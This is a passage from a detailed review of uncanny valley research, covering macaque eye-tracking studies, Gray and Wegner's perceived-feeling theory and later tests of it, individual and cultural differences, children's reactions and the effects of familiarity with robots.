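Macaque monkeys rely on faces to recognise each other and are at risk from infection, so explanations based on vision or disease could apply to them. But they are very unlikely to have ideas about what separates living creatures from machines. Carp, Santistevan and colleagues (2022), in *Monkey visual attention does not fall into the uncanny valley*, therefore argue that an uncanny valley in monkeys would support the idea that the reaction evolved, while its absence would favour an explanation based on how humans understand themselves.

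The first test was Steckenfinger and Ghazanfar's *Monkey visual behavior falls into the uncanny valley* (2009). Five male long-tailed macaques saw photographs of monkeys' faces, crude synthetic faces and realistic synthetic faces while a camera tracked their eyes. They looked least often at the realistic synthetic faces. Princeton University's *Like humans, monkeys fall into the 'uncanny valley'* (2009) described the animals as unsettled, but eye movements alone can't show that. The crude face was also grey with red pupils, while the realistic one had natural colours. *Macaque Gaze Responses to the Primatar* (2020) points out that the monkeys may have looked longer at the crude face because it was odd. In the 2020 experiment, neither long-tailed nor rhesus macaques avoided a realistic virtual head.

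A group at the University of Tübingen then built a better avatar, a computer-animated monkey's head with fur, wrinkles and movements recorded from real monkeys. Siebert, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *A Naturalistic Dynamic Monkey Head Avatar Elicits Species-Typical Reactions*, showed it to eight rhesus macaques, along with a version without fur, a grey version, a wireframe drawing and videos of a real monkey. The animals avoided looking at the intermediate versions, the furless and grey ones, but not at the wireframe or the best avatar. The avoidance was stronger when the heads moved, as Mori would have expected, and was accompanied by signs of physical arousal. These signs make unease a more plausible explanation than boredom, although the heart recordings failed for three of the animals, and the researchers couldn't compare pupil size between versions because they differed in brightness.

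Carp and colleagues found almost no sign of an uncanny valley in eleven rhesus macaques, which looked about as often, and for about as long, at real faces as at four computer-altered versions. The few traces of a dip included fewer glances at the eyes of the most realistic altered face when its expression was neutral. The results may differ from those of Siebert and colleagues because that team made its avatar less realistic by removing fur and then colour, whereas Carp and colleagues kept both at every level. A bald or grey monkey could look ill to another monkey, so Siebert's monkeys may have avoided signs of disease, or a mismatch between natural movement and unnatural skin, rather than intermediate realism itself.

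The newest study, *Realistic monkey body animation reveals an uncanny valley in macaque body perception* (Martini, Bognár and colleagues, 2026, from Tübingen and Leuven), tests whole bodies instead of faces. The researchers animated a furry avatar from video of real macaques and reduced its realism in the same steps. Eight male rhesus macaques watched 2.4-second clips of the avatars walking or making a submissive turn. They looked at the full avatar much as they looked at the real videos. The number of times their eyes settled on the picture followed a U shape across the five levels of realism and was lowest for the grey avatar. Because every avatar made the same movements, motion can't explain the dip, and the researchers also ruled out simple differences such as how eye-catching the pictures were.

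The U differs somewhat from Mori's valley. Its low point was at the grey avatar, the second least realistic of the five and far from the lifelike end, whether or not the avatar moved. Glances at the grey avatar also lasted longer on average. Martini and colleagues explain that when viewing time is fixed, longer glances go with fewer glances, but a long look could equally mean curiosity. This study recorded no bodily arousal, so its evidence of unease is weaker than that from the 2020 faces.

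Together with the arousal in the earlier Tübingen study, the results make it likely that an animal can be uneasy about an artificial version of its own species without any beliefs about machine minds. People may well share this reaction. They can also wonder whether an artificial figure feels anything, and that could disturb them even when its face and movements are perfectly convincing.

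## The explanation from perceived feelings, from 2012

In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner argued that a humanlike robot unnerves people because its looks lead them to see in it a mind that can feel. The explanations from faces and movement, by contrast, would apply equally to a waxwork that everyone knows has no mind.

Gray and Wegner's argument uses the 2007 survey's division of mind into agency and experience. People already live comfortably with machines that have some agency, such as chess programs that plan several moves ahead. Gray and Wegner think experience is different because people regard it as essential to being human and as something machines lack by nature. Drivers may joke that a car is upset, but on this account they would be unnerved to learn that it really was. A robot with expressive eyes seems to feel fear or pleasure,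 which conflicts with the belief that machines can't feel, and earlier research had found that people become uneasy when something violates a deeply held expectation.

If Gray and Wegner are right, a machine without a face should also disturb people if they believe it feels. A person who can't feel should disturb people too, because they expect each other to have feelings. The extreme case is the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner experience.

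### A robot, a supercomputer and a man who can't feel

Gray and Wegner recruited people in subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for three short experiments. Participants rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), and the researchers averaged the three answers into an eeriness score. Participants used the same scale to rate experience (the capacity to feel pain and fear) and agency (the capacity to plan and exercise self-control).

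In the first experiment, 120 people watched a twelve-second video of Kaspar, a robot from the University of Hertfordshire. Some saw its humanlike face, and others saw it from behind, where only wiring and electrical parts were visible. In the second, 45 people read about a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. In the third, 44 people saw a picture of a man and read a description of his mental capacities.

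| What people saw or read about | Eeriness | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspar from the front | 1.77 | 1.71 | 1.87 |
| Kaspar from behind | 1.32 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| Computer, powerful but otherwise normal | 1.22 | 1.03 | 1.83 |
| Computer that plans and controls itself | 1.36 | 1.03 | 3.97 |
| Computer that feels hunger, fear and other emotions | 3.27 | 4.53 | 1.83 |
| Man who is "quite normal" | 1.88 | 3.68 | 4.14 |
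| Man who can't plan or make goals | 1.98 | 4.10 | 2.30 |
| Man who can't feel pain, pleasure or fear | 2.88 | 1.70 | 3.50 |

The results matched Gray and Wegner's prediction. The feeling computer was much eerier than the ordinary one, while the planning computer was hardly eerier. The man without feelings was a point eerier than the normal man, but the man who couldn't plan was not. Kaspar's face made the robot seem eerier and more capable of feeling, though no more capable of planning. People who thought Kaspar was more capable of feeling also found it eerier.

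Kaspar's scores are very low, however. Its face, which was supposed to show the uncanny valley, scored 1.77 for unease, slightly less than the 1.88 for an ordinary man in a picture. Participants also gave Kaspar only 1.71 for experience, so most of them can't have thought it felt much. The theory is about people who are disturbed because a machine seems to feel, but Kaspar hardly seemed to feel and hardly disturbed anyone. The difference in unease between the two views of Kaspar was statistically reliable, but both scores were low.

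Gray and Wegner used a mediation analysis to test whether the face made Kaspar eerier by making it seem to feel. The results fitted this explanation, but they can't establish which impression came first. People who find a face eerie may then be more likely to believe that the robot can feel. The view from behind also hides the eyes and mouth, so mismatched facial features could also explain why Kaspar seemed eerier from the front.

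About 15 people read each description in the experiments on the computer and the man. The small groups don't matter much for the computer, because the gap between the feeling computer and the ordinary one was large, with a plausible range of about 1.7 to 2.4 points. The result for the man is less certain, because his one-point gap could reflect a true difference of anywhere from a third of a point to more than one and a half points. Gray and Wegner also report that the descriptions of the man explained 49 percent of the variation in eeriness, but the test statistic they give implies 24 percent.

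It is also unclear what disturbed people about the Delta-Cray. A reader might have pitied a frightened creature locked in a cabinet, remembered a film about a murderous computer, or just found it bizarre that a computer could be hungry. Gray and Wegner asked 28 other people how well words like "hunger" and "self-control" describe typical computers and typical humans. The gap between humans and computers was about as wide for agency as for experience. This is awkward for the theory, because if people expect computers to lack self-control as much as hunger, a computer with self-control should also violate their expectations, yet it disturbed almost nobody.

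They answer that people's stated views differ from their deeper ones. In two follow-up studies, people said when asked directly that agency was more characteristic of the human mind than experience, but in a timed association test they linked the human mind more strongly with experience. This may be right, but then the theory depends on an expectation that people don't report.

### The uncanny valley of mind

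Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler named the idea the "uncanny valley of mind" in 2017. As Digital Trends reported, they had 92 people put on virtual-reality headsets and watch the same scene of digital characters making small talk. They told some participants that people controlled the characters and others that a computer did, and they described the conversation as either scripted or spontaneous. The scene was eeriest to those who believed that the computer was making up the conversation by itself.

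Odd proportions or dull eyes can't explain the result, because the picture never changed. But a computer that chats spontaneously seems to decide what to say as well as respond to feelings, so the experiment doesn't show whether agency or experience caused the unease.

Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) tested feeling and agency separately in four online experiments, in which people read descriptions of robots. People found a robot that could feel eerier than one that could plan and control itself, which they found eerier than one that was just a tool. Agency may therefore also cause some unease, an effect Gray and Wegner could easily have missed with 15 readers per description. The robot's gender made no difference, but its mental abilities had a weaker effect when people read that it would work in nursing.

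The nursing result suggests a change to the theory, because a machine's job shouldn't matter much if people think feelings are contrary to a machine's nature. People may instead consider what the feelings are for. They can see why a nurse might need feelings, but have more trouble seeing why a supercomputer would need to feel hungry.

In a later experiment, 115 adults rated an imaginary smart speaker. Grundke, Stein and Appel cite it in *Mind-Reading Machines* as a sign that the findings about robots generalise. Each participant read that the speaker could only feel, only plan, do both or do neither. Participants found the speaker that could only feel eerier than the one that could only plan and the one that could do neither. They found the speaker that could do both significantly eerier than the one that could do neither, but its difference from the one that could only plan narrowly missed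 statistical significance. Adding the ability to plan did not make the speaker's feelings acceptable.

Grundke and colleagues found that people can find a robot they read about eerie even when it has no feelings of its own. In two experiments, with 335 and 536 participants, people read about a robot named Ellix that could detect either its user's thoughts or its user's emotions. They found the thought-detecting robot eerier. Grundke and colleagues had expected this because people are used to others noticing their moods but not reading their thoughts. The first experiment excluded 39 people who had mixed up the two robots, so some readers evidently paid little attention to the difference.

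Eeriness scores can reflect many different concerns, as the Ellix example shows. A reader may dislike a thought-reading robot because it threatens their privacy, which has little to do with whether machines can feel. Similar worries could affect ratings of other imaginary machines. For example, readers might worry that a computer that feels fear would do something drastic to protect itself. Readers' religious beliefs and attitudes to technology may also matter, and Grundke et al. (2024) examined such traits.

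### Robots that seemed eerier with less mind

Quadflieg, Ul-Haq and Mavridis (2016), in *Now you feel it, now you don't*, let people form their own impressions of robots instead of telling them what a machine could do, as researchers did in the experiments with descriptions. They showed 155 online participants 40 pictures of one type of robot with a person, in scenes that ranged from giving directions to giving a hug. Participants rated each robot on seven-point scales, including how eerie, intelligent and alive it seemed and whether it seemed able to have emotions.

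Robots that seemed more capable of emotion were slightly less eerie, by 0.07 points for each extra point of perceived capacity. The link with intelligence was stronger, at 0.19 points. When Quadflieg and colleagues also accounted for how alive and human the robots seemed, the link with emotion disappeared, but robots that seemed more alive were still less eerie. This last link was stronger among women.

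The online participants also found robots less believable the more the robots seemed to feel. This fits Gray and Wegner's premise that people don't expect machines to have feelings. But the robots that violated this expectation were not eerier, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the violation disturbs people.

In a second study, 106 students and staff at New York University Abu Dhabi judged 20 of the scenes with a robot and 20 matching scenes with two people. A sign above the screen defined eeriness as a strange and slightly frightening feeling, so that everyone would rate the same thing. Participants found people in the pictures eerier when those people seemed less able to feel, which supports the result for the man without feelings. A robot's apparent ability to feel made no difference to how eerie it seemed. The best predictor of a robot's eeriness was how useless it seemed.

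Quadflieg and colleagues cite a related finding by Waytz and Norton that people found a robot capable of emotion less eerie as a social worker than as a data analyst. Together with the result for nursing, this suggests that people are more comfortable with a robot's mind when it suits the robot's job.

These studies also have weaknesses. They used still pictures, in which only posture and setting changed how much the robots seemed to feel. Participants gave all the ratings for a picture together, so someone who liked a robot might have rated it more favorably on every scale. This could explain the online results, where the eeriness scale ran from reassuring to eerie, better than the Abu Dhabi results.

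Both sets of results could be right, because the researchers asked different questions. A robot that hugs someone convincingly may seem "able to have emotions" in the sense that it handles an emotional situation well. People who read about the Delta-Cray had to accept as a fact that a machine was afraid.

### Granting life and then withdrawing it

In 2015, Shensheng Wang, Scott Lilienfeld and Philippe Rochat proposed almost the reverse of Gray and Wegner's theory. They argued that people first see an android as alive and then stop seeing it that way, and that this change is linked to the eerie feeling. They called this the dehumanisation hypothesis, after the term for denying full humanity to other people.

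The idea depends on people detecting a face faster than they can tell whether it is alive. They can detect a face within about a tenth of a second, and they tend to see a mind behind anything with a face. In brain recordings, dolls' faces and human faces both produce an early response, but only human faces produce a sustained response after about 400 milliseconds. An android's face would therefore register as a face at first and as lifeless shortly afterward.

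Wang, Cheong and colleagues (2020), in *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception*, tested this by varying viewing time. At Emory University, 58 students saw 57 faces for a tenth of a second each, then saw them all again for half a second, and again for a full second. Each time, they rated how alive the face looked, from 1 to 6.

| Viewing time | Human faces | Android faces | Mechanical robot faces |
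|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 5.07 | 3.14 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 seconds | 4.90 | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| 1 second | 4.93 | 2.37 | 1.08 |

Only the android faces seemed much less animate with longer viewing. In two further studies, with 22 students each, Wang and colleagues showed each face normally for a tenth of a second, then replaced it with either a blurred version or one that kept only the fine detail. The androids' animacy no longer fell with longer viewing, and their eeriness dropped from 4.39 to 3.99 with only fine detail and from 4.07 to 3.83 with blurring. Neither change made human or mechanical faces reliably less eerie.

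Everyone saw the shortest exposures first, so the effects of viewing time are hard to separate from those of repetition. By the time students saw an android for half a second, they had already seen it once and might have remembered that it was a robot. Wang and colleagues chose this order because a long look would have affected the judgment of a short one, but a short look can also affect a later judgment.

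Their own figures suggest that this happened. In the further studies, students rated the faces in a normal round and then in a round with altered versions. The faces shown for a tenth of a second were the same in both rounds, but the androids' animacy ratings fell from 3.46 to 2.69 in one study and from 3.52 to 2.80 in the other. These drops are almost as large as those that Wang and colleagues attribute to longer viewing. Students had probably learned which faces belonged to androids. If so, the altered versions may have stopped the decline with longer viewing partly because the ratings had already fallen.

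The experiment is also a less direct test of Gray and Wegner's theory than it seems. Wang and colleagues assume that the theory requires an android to seem lifeless at first and to gain a mind as people keep looking. Gray and Wegner made no claim about the first second of viewing. They also measured whether people thought a robot could feel, while the Emory students judged whether a face looked alive. Someone could stop seeing an android as alive within half a second and still wonder a minute later whether it felt anything.

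### Telling people that robots can't feel

The two accounts suggest different advice for a hotel with an android at the desk. If Gray and Wegner are right, the hotel should tell guests that the android feels nothing. On the dehumanisation account, denying the android a mind might make guests more uneasy. Yam, Bigman and Gray (2021), in *Reducing the uncanny valley by dehumanizing humanoid robots*, tested the first piece of advice, eventually at a real hotel.

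In the first study, 299 Americans watched the video of Kaspar's face. Those who tended to dehumanise others, for example by agreeing that some people deserve to be treated like animals, attributed less feeling to Kaspar and found it less eerie. In the second study, 782 people saw Kaspar with either its face or its mechanical parts showing. Half of them had first read that robots can't feel love, pain or pleasure and are just "a collection of cold silicon circuits". This message reduced the humanlike Kaspar's eeriness rating from 2.90 to 2.27 on a scale from 1 to 7, but made no reliable difference to the mechanical Kaspar's rating.

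The third study took place at the Henn na Hotel in Sasebo, Japan, where robots handle most of the daily work. A research assistant greeted 349 guests before they checked in with a humanoid or a non-humanoid receptionist, and told some of them that robots can't feel. The message lowered the humanoid's eeriness from 3.93 to 3.14, about the same as the non-humanoid's, and guests were just as satisfied with the service.

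This is the best evidence that beliefs about feelings can affect comfort with a robot that is actually present. Guests had to use the robots to get a room. The message didn't change perceived agency, so it hadn't simply made the robots seem less capable in every way.

But the message may have reduced eeriness mostly in ways other than lowering perceived feeling. In the online study, a one-point rise in perceived feeling went with a rise of about 0.26 points in eeriness. The message lowered the humanlike robot's perceived feeling by 0.81 points, so its eeriness should have fallen by about 0.21, but it fell by 0.63. In the hotel study, the same calculation predicts a drop of 0.27, and the actual drop was 0.79. The change in perceived feeling therefore accounts for only about a third of the drop in eeriness in both studies. Yam and colleagues acknowledge that the message might also have worked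 by making it clearer what kind of thing the robot was.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, as Yam and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who has just heard from a staff member that the receptionist is just a set of circuits may be embarrassed to call it creepy. Yam and colleagues suggest leaving more time between the message and the questions.

### Machines that people read about and machines that they see

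In 2024 MacDorman challenged Gray and Wegner's theory with a new experiment and a meta-regression, a meta-analysis that also tests which features of the studies go with larger or smaller results. Across the ten experiments in the meta-regression, people found machines they had only read about eerier than machines they had seen.

People can be disturbed by the Delta-Cray without seeing it. This is a serious problem for an explanation of the uncanny valley, because Mori's examples were things that people look at or touch. Reading about the Delta-Cray may cause a different reaction from seeing an android's face, even if people describe both reactions as creepy.

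MacDorman's experiment tested the theory's central claim by changing people's beliefs about whether machines can feel. If humanlike robots are eerie because they seem to feel, they should seem eerier to people persuaded that machines can feel and less eerie to people persuaded that they can't. MacDorman takes the experiment as evidence against the theory, and has long preferred explanations based on perception, such as mismatched features.

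The difference between reading and seeing doesn't refute the theory by itself. Describing the computer as able to feel raised its perceived experience by 3.5 points compared with the ordinary computer, while Kaspar's face raised the robot's by only 0.41. Machines may be eerier in descriptions because a sentence can make a machine seem to have feelings far more effectively than a face can. Ten experiments are also few for a meta-regression, and those that use descriptions differ from the others in many ways besides the lack of a picture.

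But if a humanlike face makes people attribute so little feeling to a robot, perceived feelings can explain only a small part of why such faces are eerie. Gray and Wegner themselves wrote that facial features and the avoidance of threats also contribute, and that the macaque experiment of 2009 suggests the reaction doesn't always depend on seeing a mind.

Descriptions may also have less effect once people meet the machine. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), researchers changed how much mind people saw in a robot online by varying its description and behavior. The effects did not replicate when they combined the two in an experiment with a real robot. They tentatively suggest that a single change has more influence online because people see only part of an interaction. The hotel result suggests the opposite, but its message was much blunter than most descriptions, and guests answered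 the questions right after checking in.

### Matter over mind

The newest test is the "Matter Over Mind" experiment in Ratajczyk's *Perceiving Artificial Agents* (2025), in which 116 people played a conversational game with a character in virtual reality. The researchers varied whether the character looked like a robot or a person, and whether they told participants that an AI or another user controlled it. Participants rated the character's eeriness and likability, while sensors recorded their heart rate and skin conductance.

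The robot-looking character was eerier than the human-looking one. Believing they were talking to an AI rather than a person made no reliable difference to how eerie participants found the characters, and it didn't change the effect of looks. According to Ratajczyk, emotional cues in the conversation didn't make the characters eerier either. Gray and Wegner's theory suggests instead that an AI would cause the most unease when it looked human and seemed to have feelings.

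The belief did affect other reactions. People who thought they were talking to another user had higher heart rates, so they had evidently taken in what the researchers told them. People also liked the characters better when looks and mind matched, as with an AI that looked like a robot or a user who looked like a person. Matched characters seemed to behave more realistically, which explained at least part of the extra liking. Violating people's expectations about a character's mind therefore made them like it less but did not make it eerier, which a study measuring only liking would not have shown.

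This experiment is limited as evidence about androids. It compared one robot with one person, and the robot had an LED mouth and no detailed facial expressions, so neither was near the bottom of Mori's valley. Being an AI also doesn't imply having feelings, and participants could easily believe that the AI felt nothing. With about 58 people per group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of half a standard deviation, but it could have missed a smaller one. Stein and Ohler did find that beliefs about who controlled a conversation affected eeriness, although their participants only watched.

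Ratajczyk suggests that the robot was eerie because people couldn't read any emotion in its face. If so, it disturbed them by showing too little feeling, like the man without feelings in 2012 and the people in pictures that Quadflieg and colleagues studied. That would make it harder to argue that people are comfortable with a machine as long as it doesn't seem to feel.

The evidence supports a narrower theory than Gray and Wegner originally proposed. Several teams have found that people are disturbed when they read that a machine can feel. This effect is too large and consistent to dismiss, though it weakens when the feelings suit the machine's job. The evidence that perceived feelings make an android's face eerie is much weaker, and mismatched features and people's long experience with real faces explain that reaction better. The theory may therefore apply best to machines that have no face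 but talk about their feelings. Gray and Wegner suggested in 2012 that a sophisticated chatbot that conveyed emotions might be unnerving.

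## Differences between people and the effect of familiarity, from 2015

The explanations of eeriness, from mismatched features to perceived feelings, are all about people in general, and researchers mostly tested them by comparing average ratings. Averages can hide opposite reactions. In this invented example, ten museum visitors rate the eeriness of two robots from 1 to 7.

| Visitors | Mechanical robot | Android | Difference |
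|---|---|---|---|
| Five who are unnerved by the android | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Five who are more at ease with it | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Average of all ten | 3 | 4 | +1 |

People can rate an android as slightly eerier on average even when no individual finds it slightly eerier, if some find it much eerier and others do not. For this reason, Burleigh (2015) argues in *A challenge to the study of individual differences in uncanny valley sensitivity* that researchers should look at each person's pattern of responses instead of relying on group averages.

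People may well react to humanlike robots in opposite ways. *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley* (Schein and Gray, 2015) describes pilot data in which most people found robots less attractive as they became more human, while autistic people found the humanlike ones more attractive. Schein and Gray think that autistic people are less inclined to read a mind into a pair of eyes, and so are less likely to see a robot with eyes as able to feel. The data are preliminary and concern attractiveness, not eeriness.

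### Squeamishness, anxiety and dislike of uncertainty

MacDorman and Entezari (2015), in *Individual differences predict sensitivity to the uncanny valley*, made the first attempt to find out which traits go with a strong reaction to androids. Nearly 500 undergraduates in the American Midwest answered questionnaires on nine traits, then rated videos of a robot vacuum cleaner, a humanoid robot, three androids and a man. The table shows how closely six of the traits were linked to the students' ratings of the androids, where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

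| Trait | Link with eeriness | Link with warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of emotional contact with robots | 0.41 | −0.38 |
| Being disturbed by reminders of the body, such as corpses | 0.34 | −0.21 |
| Belief that humans are fundamentally unlike robots | 0.28 | −0.37 |
| Anxiety | 0.18 | −0.13 |
| Worry about making mistakes | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Religious fundamentalism | 0.12 | −0.24 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common. That share is 17 percent for dislike of emotional contact with robots and about 1 percent for religious fundamentalism, so most of these traits predict very little about how a particular person will react. The strongest correlation is also nearly circular, because the questionnaire asks whether people would feel relaxed talking with robots, and those who wouldn't are bound to like androids less.

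Squeamishness is more interesting because it fits Mori's guess that eeriness protects people from corpses and similar dangers. People were asked, for example, whether it would bother them to touch a dead body or see a preserved hand in a jar. But two of the androids had open skulls with wires showing, and the third had a hand that wobbled like gelatin. These features could disgust a squeamish person, so the result may not hold for intact androids.

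Women rated the androids eerier than men did, 0.88 against 0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3. Women also scored higher on squeamishness and nearly every other trait measured, which may account for some of the gap. One android, Jules, spoke about the pain of missing its creator, and the students rated it both the eeriest and the warmest of the six figures.

A high eeriness score for androids doesn't by itself show a strong reaction to human likeness. Someone who gives a mechanical robot a 5 and an android a 6 has a higher android score than someone who gives them 1 and 5, but the second person reacts much more strongly to human likeness. Lischetzke, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2017) raise this problem with the 2015 results in *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley and Individuals’ Need for Structure*. MacDorman and Entezari have a partial answer, since none of the nine traits predicted how eerie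 the students found the man, though he was the only human in the videos.

Lischetzke and colleagues estimated a separate curve for each person. In their larger experiment, 316 people in Germany, mostly students, each rated 28 faces from a set that blended robots into humans in seven steps. Differences between people accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in how human the faces seemed, but 19 percent in how eerie they seemed.

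All the curves dipped in the middle and differed mainly in depth. This is evidence that no large group of people reacts in the opposite way. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because the statistical model estimates each person's curve partly from everyone else's, which pulls unusual curves towards the average.

The dip was deeper for people who dislike uncertain and unpredictable situations. This would fit the idea that eeriness comes from doubt about what a thing is, though that explanation has done badly in other tests. The link didn't appear in a smaller experiment with 226 people, and it weakened when Lischetzke and colleagues used participants' own ratings of human likeness instead of the steps of the blend. They call the evidence tentative.

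### Who minds a machine with a mind

Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024), in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, looked for traits that change how people react to a machine that can think and feel. They ran the same experiment with 391 people in Germany and 617 in the United States. Participants answered questions about themselves, read about a robot, again named Ellix, and rated its eeriness from 1 to 7. In one version Ellix was a simple tool, and in the other it could plan, make moral choices and feel hunger, fear and pleasure.

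The thinking and feeling Ellix was eerier in both countries (3.38 vs. 1.91 in Germany and 3.78 vs. 2.40 in the United States). Two of the four traits changed the size of that gap. Below, "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Trait | Gap in Germany, low to high | Gap in the United States, low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes to robots | 1.07 to 1.96 | 1.10 to 1.63 |
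| Affinity for technology | 2.00 to 0.97 | 1.67 to 1.00 |

Religiosity did not change the gap in either country. Germans who were more religious found both versions of Ellix eerier, but this was not true of Americans. The tendency to anthropomorphise, measured with questions such as whether a car has free will, had no reliable effect either, although people who scored high on it showed a somewhat smaller gap in both countries and the result narrowly missed significance. This may be a real effect, since someone used to crediting a car with moods should find a robot with moods less strange.

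These traits changed how strongly people reacted to a mind in a machine, but not the direction of the reaction. Even people who liked technology found the Ellix that could feel eerier on average. In the United States, attitudes to robots explained 28 percent of the variation in eeriness regardless of which Ellix people read about, while their effect on the difference between versions explained less than half a percent more. People who dislike robots mostly dislike all of them, including the harmless tool. Each participant read only one description, so there is no way to tell from the experiment which people would prefer a robot with a mind.

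### Children under nine

If people evolved to avoid signs of disease or death, even small children should find a humanlike robot creepier than a mechanical one. If the reaction depends on knowing what machines are supposed to be like, it should appear only once children have learned this. In *Creepiness Creeps In*, Brink, Gray and Wellman tested these predictions with 240 children aged 3 to 18, most of them visitors to a natural history museum.

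Each child watched one of the two Kaspar videos from the 2012 experiment, which show either the robot's humanlike face or the wiring at the back of its head. The children rated how nice or creepy the robot was and how weird or happy it made them feel. They also said whether it could, for example, think for itself or feel pain. Then they answered the same questions about Nao, the small plastic humanoid. The researchers subtracted Nao's creepiness score from Kaspar's to allow for children who call every robot creepy.

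Younger children found the two views of Kaspar about equally creepy. From about age nine, children reliably found the face creepier than the wiring, and the difference kept growing until at least 16. The change around nine was gradual, with an estimated effect of 0.13 at age eight and 0.18 at nine, where it became statistically significant.

Four-year-olds also found a robot less creepy the more they believed it could think and feel. This link was strong at that age but had faded by age ten. Among the oldest children it was reversed, as in Gray and Wegner's adults, but there were too few of these children to be sure.

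Brink and colleagues conclude that children acquire the unease. Small children expect robots to have minds, so they welcome signs of one. Older children have learned that machines don't think or feel, and a robot that looks as if it might do either contradicts what they know. To check that the youngest children understood the questions, the researchers asked twenty other three-year-olds to pick the creepy or weird toy from a pair. They chose correctly 90 percent of the time.

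The results are hard to reconcile with an inborn reaction that is fully present in early childhood. They don't rule out one that matures later, as many inherited traits do. They also don't show that the reaction depends on learning about minds. Children also get better at reading faces over those years, and the theory that expertise makes people sensitive to flawed faces would predict the same delay. Because the study compared different children at each age, it can't show how any one child changed, and it tested only one robot, which adults had found barely unnerving.

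### Japan and the West

Many people believe that the Japanese are more at ease with robots than Westerners are. ZME Science's *Westerners cheat AI agents while Japanese treat them with respect* repeats this idea and says the Japanese fondness for robots goes back to the cartoon hero Astro Boy. Kaplan's explanation, as summarised by Kamide et al. (2024), is that Western societies see the artificial as opposed to the natural, while Japanese culture sees the two as connected.

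*Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (Castelo and Sarvary, 2022) tested how comfort changes as robots become more humanlike in body and mind. According to Kamide et al., Americans became less comfortable and Japanese participants did not. But in Kanya's 2024 thesis, *Cultural Variations in Human Agent Interaction*, Japanese participants felt more discomfort than Austrians about a robot called Sota. Kanya concludes that the study does not confirm Japan's reputation as a robot-friendly country.

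Both results could be right. For example, if Americans' comfort fell from 5 to 3 as a robot became more humanlike, while Japanese people's comfort stayed at 3.5, Japanese people would be less comfortable than Americans with a plain robot but more comfortable with an android. The popular belief is that Japanese people like robots in general and also mind human likeness less. The first claim doesn't hold up well, but the second has some support.

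Comparisons between countries are also unusually hard to trust. Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, describe the earlier literature as confused and note that it relied almost entirely on questionnaires. Questionnaires are also hard to translate without changing their meaning, as the trouble with *shinwakan* shows.

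Newer work doesn't settle the matter. ZME Science reports research by Karpus in which Japanese people treated AI agents more fairly than Westerners did, but people can treat a machine fairly without feeling comfortable around it. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users*, about a study published online in September 2025, says people are generally willing to use home-care robots as long as they think the robots benefit society. Being willing to use a helpful machine is also different from being at ease with one that seems alive.

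### Three meetings

Almost all the evidence on eeriness comes from first impressions. People tend to warm to neutral things they encounter repeatedly, and strong reactions often weaken with repetition. But more contact with a person someone already dislikes can deepen the dislike, so it isn't obvious how repeated contact with an android will change people's reactions to it.

Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2015), in *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, had 58 Japanese students meet either Geminoid HI-2, a later android copy of Ishiguro, or Robovie R2, a mechanical-looking robot with a head and arms. They gave both robots a childlike synthetic voice and jerky movements, which suited Robovie but clashed with the android's adult male body. Each student made small talk with the robot, then had mock interviews with it for two jobs, in which a hidden operator made the robot either friendly,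 with nods and approving sounds, or rude and unimpressed.

Average eeriness on a five-point scale fell from 3.25 after the first meeting to 3.11 after the third. The android remained eerier than Robovie by about the same amount, and a timed word-sorting test showed no change for either robot. Złotowski and colleagues conclude that contact alone reduces eeriness, but the drop is tiny, and the direct comparison between the first and third meetings was not significant by the usual standard. All three meetings also took place within about an hour.

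Students liked the friendly Robovie much better than the rude one (4.15 against 3.26), but whether the android was friendly or rude made no reliable difference to how much they liked it. They also credited both robots with fewer traits such as warmth and emotion after the first meeting, which suggests that familiarity made the robots seem less human. They saw more of these traits in the mechanical Robovie than in the android, even though the android had a human face.

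In *I Can See it in Your Eyes*, Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2021) had 52 students at Uppsala University meet a robot three times over about two weeks. The students chatted and played a map game with Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto it from inside. The face was humanlike, mechanical or a blend of the two. Discomfort fell from 2.02 after the first session to 1.77 after the second and 1.64 after the third, on a seven-point scale, though people didn't find the robot any more or less humanlike over time.

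The students also wore eye-tracking glasses, because Perugia and colleagues wanted to detect unease without stopping to give them a questionnaire. It wasn't clear in advance whether uneasy students would look at the robot more or less. People look more at those they like, but they also stare at what is strange, and in an earlier experiment people had looked longer at an android's eyes than at a girl's. Here, students who looked at the robot less during the final chat of a session reported more discomfort. In the first session, students looked at the robot for 73 percent of the opening chat and 58 percent of the closing one. By the third session, the share held steady at about 68 percent, which the researchers take as a sign that people had got used to the robot.

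However, gaze accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in discomfort, so it can't replace asking people. The analysis also treated each student's three sessions as if they came from three different people, which makes the link look more certain than it is. The blended face, which the researchers expected to be uncanny, caused no more discomfort than the other two. The experiment therefore shows that mild discomfort with a fairly harmless robot fades, but it doesn't show that people get used to an eerie one.

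Eeriness probably fades a little with contact, but these experiments ran for only three meetings, and the only experiment with an android lasted an hour. Neither is close to the months that some users spend living with AI companions.

Brink and colleagues expect familiarity to take effect over a much longer period. If children grow up with humanlike robots that appear to have minds, they may never learn to find such robots strange, and the uncanny valley could disappear for them but persist for today's adults. The children in their study watched Kaspar in 2015 and 2016, so showing the same two videos to nine-year-olds now would be a simple way to test whether this has begun.

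## Synthetic voices, from 2018

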